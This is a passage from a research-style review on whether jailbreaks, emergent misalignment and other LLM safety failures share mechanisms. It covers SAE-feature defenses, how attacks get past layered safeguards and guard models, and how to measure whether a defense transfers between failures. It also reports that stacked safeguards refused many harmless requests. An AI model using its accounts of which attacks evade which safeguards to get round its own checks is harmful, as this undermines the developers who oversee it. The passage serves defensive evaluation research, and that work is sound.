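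The researchers selected features using five templates and tested CC-Delta on twelve jailbreaks. Seven of the jailbreaks were new to the defense, including six that rewrite the request instead of surrounding it. The researchers also tested a thirteenth attack, which adapts to the model's replies. In all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness on the unseen attacks better than steering with the raw difference in means. The researchers take this to suggest that the features are "tied to the jailbreak mechanism rather than surface-level formatting".

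An August 2026 study challenges that interpretation. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) measured how much of the preceding text affects a feature. If p_t is the share of the influence that comes from token t, the feature's nonlocality is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + ... + p_T log₂ p_T)

If eight tokens contribute equally, H is 3 bits. If all the influence comes from one token, H is 0.

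They repeated CC-Delta's selection and found that 21 of the 25 features had a nonlocality of 0. These features fired almost exclusively on the first token of the plain request, where there is no earlier text to affect them. A template puts other text before the request, so that token is no longer at the start and the features stop firing on it. The selection had mostly found features that mark position, even though, to exclude template effects, CC-Delta discards features that shift in more than 95% of examples.

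Lin and colleagues then steered with the two groups separately and measured how often the model resisted a template that the selection had not used:

| Steering | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| All 25 features | 88.7% |
| 21 positional features | 91.1% |
| 4 content features | 50.4% |
| Random direction, same strength as the positional features | 63.0% |
| Random direction, same strength as all 25 | 77.5% |

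The positional features produced the whole benefit. A random direction achieved about 70% of the gain from all 25 features, so much of the protection came from pushing the activations hard enough. But a random push as strong as that of the positional features achieved only about 30% of their gain.

Lin and colleagues tested only one unseen attack, and their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was not one of the four in the original study. Their results therefore don't explain why CC-Delta worked on requests that an attacker had completely rewritten, but they show that transfer to a new attack is not enough to establish that a defense targets a common mechanism. Feature overlap could mislead in the same way, because any two templates that put text before the request could share the positional features, and a researcher might mistake this for a common way of defeating refusal.

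CC-Delta's steering can affect failures that don't use the steered features, which also weakens the link between overlap and transfer. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, adding fixed amounts to a set of features is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation. The defense adds that vector to every token it steers, whether or not the features are active. Clamping features to zero, by contrast, has no effect on a failure that doesn't use them.

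### Overlap and transfer side by side

The table below includes studies with only one of the two measurements, because they are often the basis for claims about the other.

| Study | Compared | SAE features? | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Experts for three kinds of jailbreak | No | High, by uniform chance | Partial and uneven |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Attention heads in three misaligned models | No | High | Head outputs partly interchangeable; fitted defense not tested |
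| Saiyed and colleagues | Features active on adversarial suffixes | Yes | High | Attacks transferred weakly between models |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Features in models trained on different data | Yes | Mixed: one feature in all, others specific | Present |
| *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* | Features in models trained on three domains | Yes | Some features shared; no overall figure | Present for some features, absent for others |
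| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Features shifted by jailbreak templates | Yes | Not measured between attacks | Present |
| Jin and colleagues | Loss gradients for hallucinations and jailbreaks | No | Not measured | Present |

If low feature overlap means that two failures need separate defenses, a defense against one should not transfer to the other. None of these studies shows both low overlap and a lack of transfer. Vennemeyer and colleagues' work on sycophancy comes closest, because steering along nearly perpendicular directions had selective effects, but it did not compare SAE features or test a defense. The study that found no features common to refusal and sycophancy did not test a defense either. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* tested whether training against sycophancy would strengthen refusal, but did not compare features. Zeng and colleagues'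 backdoor study refitted its defense for every attack, so it did not test transfer.

High overlap did not guarantee much transfer either. Results in the studies with the highest overlaps ranged from a loss of protection to nearly complete interchangeability, but the studies measured transfer so differently that their results are hard to compare.

### How failures with different features can share a defense

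One possibility is that different features lead to the same later step. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal signal r is at least 2, and

r = 5 − a − b

Failure A raises feature a to 4 and leaves b at 0, while failure B raises b to 4 and leaves a at 0. In both cases r falls to 1 and the model complies. The failures share no features at the layer where a and b appear. Holding a at zero stops A but doesn't affect B. However, a defense that adds 2 to r stops both, even if its developer has only seen A.

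The same two failures are therefore independent for one defense but not for the other, even though their feature overlap is zero in both cases. Whether two failures need separate defenses depends on the defense, and in particular on whether it acts before or after the point where their paths meet. Retraining on correct advice may act after that point by changing the model's general behavior, which would explain why training on health advice repaired a model damaged by training on insecure code.

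Two failures can also depend on the same property of the input. Jailbreak templates with different wording can all move the harmful request away from the start of the prompt, and most of CC-Delta's features detected this shift. Hallucinations and jailbreaks in models that accept images may be linked in a similar way. A method that changes how a model uses an image could make its descriptions more accurate and also make it less responsive to a harmful request hidden in the image. Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

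A third route is an intervention so broad that it affects many failures at once. Examples include training random experts to refuse and steering in a random direction. In another example, Saiyed and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, without selecting any features. This cut the median attack success rate from 55% to 19% for one suffix search method and from 19% to 10% for the other, even when the search could take the SAE into account.

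The protection was stronger when the SAE discarded more information. In Gemma 2 9B, suffixes made for the unmodified model succeeded 77.3% of the time. They succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that used about 11 features per token, and 21.2% of the time with one that used about 310. But broad interventions can have side effects. When Saiyed and colleagues inserted an SAE at an early layer, the model complied with more harmful requests that had no suffix. This kind of transfer can be useful, but it isn't evidence that the failures share a mechanism.

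### How failures with shared features can need different defenses

Sharing a feature does not mean relying on it equally. Suppose a failure occurs when the total contribution of its features is at least 4, and that failures A and B share one feature:

| | Shared feature | Private feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Failure B | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A defense that removes both of A's features leaves B with a total of 4, so B still occurs. A defense that removes both of B's features leaves A with 2, which stops it. The Jaccard overlap is 1/3 in both directions, but the defense transfers only from B to A. Differences like this could produce the uneven transfer between persuasion and story jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues offer a related explanation, that repairing the shared experts doesn't change the experts specific to the other attack.

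The size of the shared component also matters. An expert is a network with many weights, and two jailbreaks can produce quite different activations in it, so training it to make the model refuse one may barely change the model's response to the other. Haseeb and Tahir cite earlier work that found substantial overlap between the components models use for different tasks, so two tasks can share a component without using it for the same function. An SAE feature is much narrower than an expert, which should reduce this problem, but its effect can still depend on what else is active.

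A feature can also cause a failure without being necessary for it. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for harmful personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most harmful fine-tuning. Steering shows the effect of amplifying the feature, not how much the fine-tuned model relies on it. That difference probably explains why some of the features that best induced misalignment in other models were poor targets for suppression. If two failures share such a feature, removing it may not stop either one.

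A shared feature can have opposite effects on two failures. If high activation promotes failure A and low activation promotes failure B, a list of features chosen by the absolute size of their change will include it for both. Holding the feature at a low value would then reduce A but make B worse. A count of shared features does not reveal this unless it also records whether each feature rises or falls in each failure.

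### The missing comparison across many pairs

None of the studies above measures how overlap correlates with the transfer of defenses across many pairs of failures. Liang and colleagues come closest, with three overlaps and six measurements of transfer, but three pairs are far too few to establish a trend.

The closest equivalent compares models instead of failures. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected responses from 82 models to the same prompts and converted each response to a vector representing its meaning. They measured the distance between two models by how much their average responses differed. For each model, they then used the defense that had been best for its nearest neighbor. This worked 4.1% better than using a defense from a model by the same provider, and defenses developed on three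 well-chosen models were enough to cover the whole group.

Similarity can therefore predict transfer, at least when researchers measure similarity from behavior and compare models facing the same attacks. This doesn't establish whether similarity between the features of two failures predicts transfer within one model.

Helm and colleagues also used models' responses to one category of prompts to predict how vulnerable the models would be to attacks in other categories. Responses to harmless prompts predicted this about as well as responses to a typical harmful category. The researchers suggest that the method picks up a model's general behavior more than its specific weaknesses. If defenses mostly change that general behavior, they could transfer between many pairs of failures regardless of feature overlap. A study of whether overlap tracks transfer across many pairs would have to separate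 this general effect from any additional transfer between failures that share more features.

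## How to test independence directly

Until someone measures overlap and transfer across many pairs of failures, anyone who says that two failures are independent has to test that pair directly. Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Experiments showed that separately written programs often did not fail independently, although engineers had hoped they would.

### Separately written programs

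In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, each 327 to 1,004 lines long, that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

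Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from different universities. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail.

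Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the work. Knight and Leveson, who had not said the method was useless, replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that, in the same data, majority votes among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

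*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Among the programs that failed at least once, there were 146 pairs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs.

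Looking different is some evidence of independence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured both how similar programs looked and whether they failed the same tests. Programs written by different AI models looked less alike than programs written by one model, and failed together less often. But majority votes among five programs achieved only 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Low feature overlap is similar evidence, because it describes how two failures look inside the model.

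### How difficulty makes failures coincide

Programs can fail together even if their authors have no influence on each other. Littlewood and colleagues explain this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

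Suppose half of the inputs are easy, with θ = 0, and half are hard, with θ = 0.2. Each program fails on 10% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. Both actually fail on 2%, because a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this reasoning to systems that detect attacks. They observe that people call teams, versions and failures independent, but only independence of failures has a formal definition. If different attacks are hard for each of two detectors to catch, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative.

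Suppose two types of attack are equally common, and each of two detectors misses 30% of attacks overall. If their misses were independent, 9% of attacks would get past both. If both detectors miss 10% of the first type and 50% of the second, 13% get past both, assuming that their misses are independent within each type. If the second detector has the opposite weaknesses, only 5% do. Each detector's overall miss rate is the same in both cases, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend evaluating detectors as a pair and by type of attack. They use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately choosing a second defense that is strong where the first is weak, which protects better than independent defenses would.

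### Three ways to measure joint failure

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards for language models. One was a guard model, a separate network that classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe. The others were two probes of the model's activations, a filter for improbable text, a check for unusual tokens, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that votes over altered copies of the request. They tested mainly on Vicuna-7B, an open model that is fairly easy to attack, using 100 harmful behaviors from a public benchmark.

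They distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviors | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it | Can an attacker get the same harmful behaviors past both? |
| Co-failure on the same inputs | Run both safeguards on identical prompts | Does one catch what the other misses? |
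| Residual of the whole stack | Attack all the safeguards together | What still gets through? |

None of these determines the others. For example, an attacker might get the same behavior past two safeguards using a different prompt for each, when either prompt would have been blocked by the other safeguard. The safeguards would then share a vulnerable behavior without failing on the same input.

For two safeguards that see the same inputs and fail at rates p₁ and p₂,

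P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If both rates are 0.2, the square root is 0.16. When the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and both safeguards fail on 4% of inputs. When ρ is 0.62, both fail on 0.04 + 0.62 × 0.16, or about 14%. The first safeguard alone would let through 20%, so the second still helps, but much less than it would if the failures were independent.

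### What the correlations between safeguards mean

Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured shared vulnerable behaviors. They attacked each safeguard three times with an automated search, and did the same to the model without any safeguard. Between pairs of attacks on the unprotected model, the behaviors on which the attacks succeeded had an average correlation of 0.620, which serves as the reference level, or null. Two safeguards would therefore need a clearly higher correlation for it to be evidence about the safeguards themselves.

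No pair's correlation clearly exceeded the null. Without the guard model, the correlations for the remaining 15 pairs ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above the null, but by at most 0.026, which is small compared with the spread of the three estimates behind the null (0.564 to 0.658).

Much of the correlation arose because some behaviors were easier to elicit than others, whatever the safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each behavior occurred in the unprotected model, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The remaining correlation could reflect something the safeguards share. It could also reflect differences in difficulty that the control missed, because three attacks per behavior measure difficulty only roughly.

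These results don't show that the safeguards are independent, since the correlations were near 0.6 and independent safeguards would have correlations near 0. They also don't show that the safeguards share a mechanism, because two attacks on a model with no safeguards were just as strongly correlated.

Most of the safeguards also changed too few responses for their mechanisms to matter. In a second experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven on the same 800 attack prompts. Four of them left the model's response unchanged on at least 770 prompts. The text filter and one of the probes blocked nothing, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with those of the unprotected model. For pairs of safeguards that change so little, the first experiment amounts to attacking an unprotected model twice, so one would expect a correlation near 0.62 whether or not their mechanisms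 are alike.

The guard model had the opposite problem. It let through only 3% of attacks, and its correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.014 and 0.110. When two safeguards have very different failure rates, their correlation can't be high. The text filter let through 72%, so its highest possible correlation with the guard is about 0.11, which is what the study found. Nearly every behavior that got past the guard must therefore also have got past the filter. Correlation and feature overlap can both be low even when one set lies almost entirely inside another.

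The results also depend on the attack and the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the first experiment with a language model that rewrites requests to get past the safeguards. Again, no pair clearly exceeded the null, which was now 0.296. But the guard model let through 19% of these attacks, up from 3%, even though there were only a thirtieth as many attempts. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more often, controlling for difficulty removed only 34% of the correlation.

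### Testing the whole stack

Attacks on all seven safeguards together succeeded on 2.3% of behaviors, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. With rates this low, the experiment could not show whether the other six safeguards added anything, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without the guard. When each of the six was attacked separately, every one had failed on 47% of behaviors, but an attack on the six combined succeeded on 57%. Attacks on the best of the six alone succeeded on 65%.

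The study attributes the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attacks could explain much of it. Each attack on the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of behaviors. With a correlation of 0.62, the identity above implies that two such attacks would both succeed on only about 67%, even with no safeguard in place. Requiring success in several separate attacks therefore makes a stack look stronger than it is. In the four pairs of safeguards that the study also tested as stacks, the separate attacks both succeeded on 59% to 67% of behaviors, while the combined attacks succeeded on 66% to 76%.

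The evidence that safeguards interact is better for harmless requests, where there is no attack to vary. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. A developer who plans to run two defenses together therefore has to test the combination, for both protection and side effects.

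### Defining a failure by what would prevent it

A developer may care less about whether two failures share a mechanism than about whether one fix would handle both. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (November 2026), Li, Hays and colleagues define a new failure along these lines. They need the definition because they estimate how likely an AI system is to fail in a way that testing has not yet revealed.

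Under one set of instructions for a language model that sorts coding agents' failures, two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent both. They belong to different modes if the second would still occur uncaught after a developer had deployed the mitigation for the first.

A mitigation counts as concrete only if it meets three conditions. It must name a specific check or other point of enforcement. Two engineers working from its description must be able to build equivalent versions. It must be clear what evidence would show whether someone had applied it. "Hold these 50 features at zero at layer 11" meets all three conditions, while "make the model more careful" does not.

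The definition suits the practical sense of independence because it doesn't depend on an SAE or on any theory of what happens inside the model. But it can merge failures that have little in common. For example, requiring a person to approve every action is a concrete defense, and it could put most of an agent's failures in one mode. The comparison should therefore include only defenses that a developer could realistically use.

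The definition also allows only a yes-or-no answer, while a defense may prevent only some cases of a failure. Li and colleagues use a language model to judge from written descriptions what a mitigation would do, but finding out its actual effects requires building and testing it.

### Measuring transfer between two failures

The direct test is to fit a defense to each failure, then measure every failure under every defense and under no defense. The results form a transfer matrix. The numbers in this one are invented:

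| Defense | Rate of failure A | Rate of failure B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| Fitted to A | 10% | 60% |
| Fitted to B | 55% | 20% |
| Random features, same strength | 64% | 68% |

The transfer ratio compares how much A's defense reduces B with how much B's own defense does:

transfer ratio from A to B = (B with no defense − B under A's defense) / (B with no defense − B under B's defense)

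In the example, B falls from 80% to 60% under A's defense and to 20% under its own, so the ratio is 20/60, or one third. The ratio for A under B's defense is 15/60, or one quarter. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, 1 means the other failure's defense works as well as the failure's own, and a negative ratio means that defense makes the failure worse.

The ratio is unreliable if B's own defense barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero. Nogueira and colleagues had this problem with their measure of the gain from voting and solved it by summing the gains before dividing. The same approach works for repeated measurements of one pair. Suppose A's defense achieves 1 of a possible 2 percentage points in one run and 6 of a possible 60 in another. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.30, but dividing the total gain by the total possible gain gives 7/62, or 0.11, which better reflects the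 evidence.

If the matrix shows that two defenses built with the same recipe each work only on their own failure, a developer needs to refit the recipe for each failure but doesn't need a new one. The study should include several kinds of defense, such as clamping features, steering, retraining and filtering inputs, because a claim of independence would cover only the kinds tested.

For failures that an attacker causes, the researcher should run all the defenses on the same prompts to see which inputs each one stops. The researcher should also adapt the attack to each defense to see whether the defense still works once an attacker knows about it.

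### Controls for generic effects

Some transfer may come from intervening at all, since steering in a random direction or training random experts also gave protection. The study therefore needs controls as strong as the fitted defenses but not aimed at either failure. For a defense that clamps features, the control could clamp the same number of random features that are active as often as the defense's features. For retraining, the control could use the same amount of unrelated data.

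In the invented example, the random features reduce B from 80% to 68%, more than half of the effect of A's defense. Measured from 68% instead of 80%, the transfer ratio falls from one third to (68 − 60)/(68 − 20), or one sixth. The original ratio is still relevant for a developer who only wants to know how much protection A's defense gives, but the lower one is more relevant to whether the failures share a mechanism.

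The researcher should also report how each defense affects harmless requests and ordinary tasks. A defense that makes the model refuse everything would have a high transfer ratio for any failure that consists of complying with a request.

### How small is small enough

A low transfer ratio could be due to chance, so each ratio needs a confidence interval. If the researcher measures each of the three rates for B on a separate set of 200 prompts, the ratio of one third would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.47. Using the same prompts for every defense usually narrows the interval, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out.

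A small study may miss a large effect, so failing to find significant transfer does not show independence. The researcher should first choose a margin below which transfer would be too small to be useful, such as a ratio of 0.2. The result supports independence only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. Suppose A's defense reduces B from 80% to 77%, a ratio of 0.05. With 100 prompts per rate, the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.24, so useful transfer remains possible. With 200 prompts per rate, it runs from about −0.08 to 0.18, which rules out useful transfer.

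The right margin depends on how serious the failure is and what drawbacks a second defense has. If the second defense is expensive or makes the model less useful, a developer might go without it for a minor failure even at a ratio of 0.2. For a dangerous failure, a developer might want the second defense even at a ratio of 0.8.

These intervals reflect only the variation due to the choice of prompts. A defense fitted again on other data may transfer differently, so the researcher should fit each one several times. Alotaibi and Ahmed's work with Llama-2 shows why two repetitions are too few. After two attacks on the unprotected model, the null average was 0.504 and no pair of defenses exceeded it. A third attack lowered that average to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it.

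Errors in judging the responses add more noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their automated grader the same input twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. They took the majority of five judgments for each response, and a person checked a sample of the results.

### Predicting transfer from overlap

A researcher can use a transfer matrix to settle whether two failures are independent, without using feature overlap. To find out whether overlap could replace this test, the researcher would have to use it to predict transfer, and should record the predictions before anyone fits a defense.

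A study of eight failures would give 28 pairs and 56 transfer ratios, one for each direction. The researcher would first record the overlap for every pair, along with its chance level, its same-failure ceiling and its variation across seeds. They would also record a predicted ratio and what result would count against the prediction. Some pairs should have high overlap and others low overlap, or overlap would vary too little to predict the transfer ratios.

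Before testing their second model, Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded their prediction that most safeguards would fail too rarely for correlations between them to be defined. They were right that the guard model would almost never fail, but the other six safeguards failed often enough to measure correlations. Because they had recorded the prediction, they could not claim afterward that they had expected this result.

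Each failure appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so the researcher should judge the correlation between overlap and transfer with a shuffle test that randomly reassigns the feature lists to the failures.

Overlap should also predict transfer better than simpler measures, such as how much each failure responds to the random control or how similar the raw activations are. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can at best predict the average of a pair's two ratios. If A's defense stops B but B's defense does nothing to A, only the transfer matrix shows which defense to keep.
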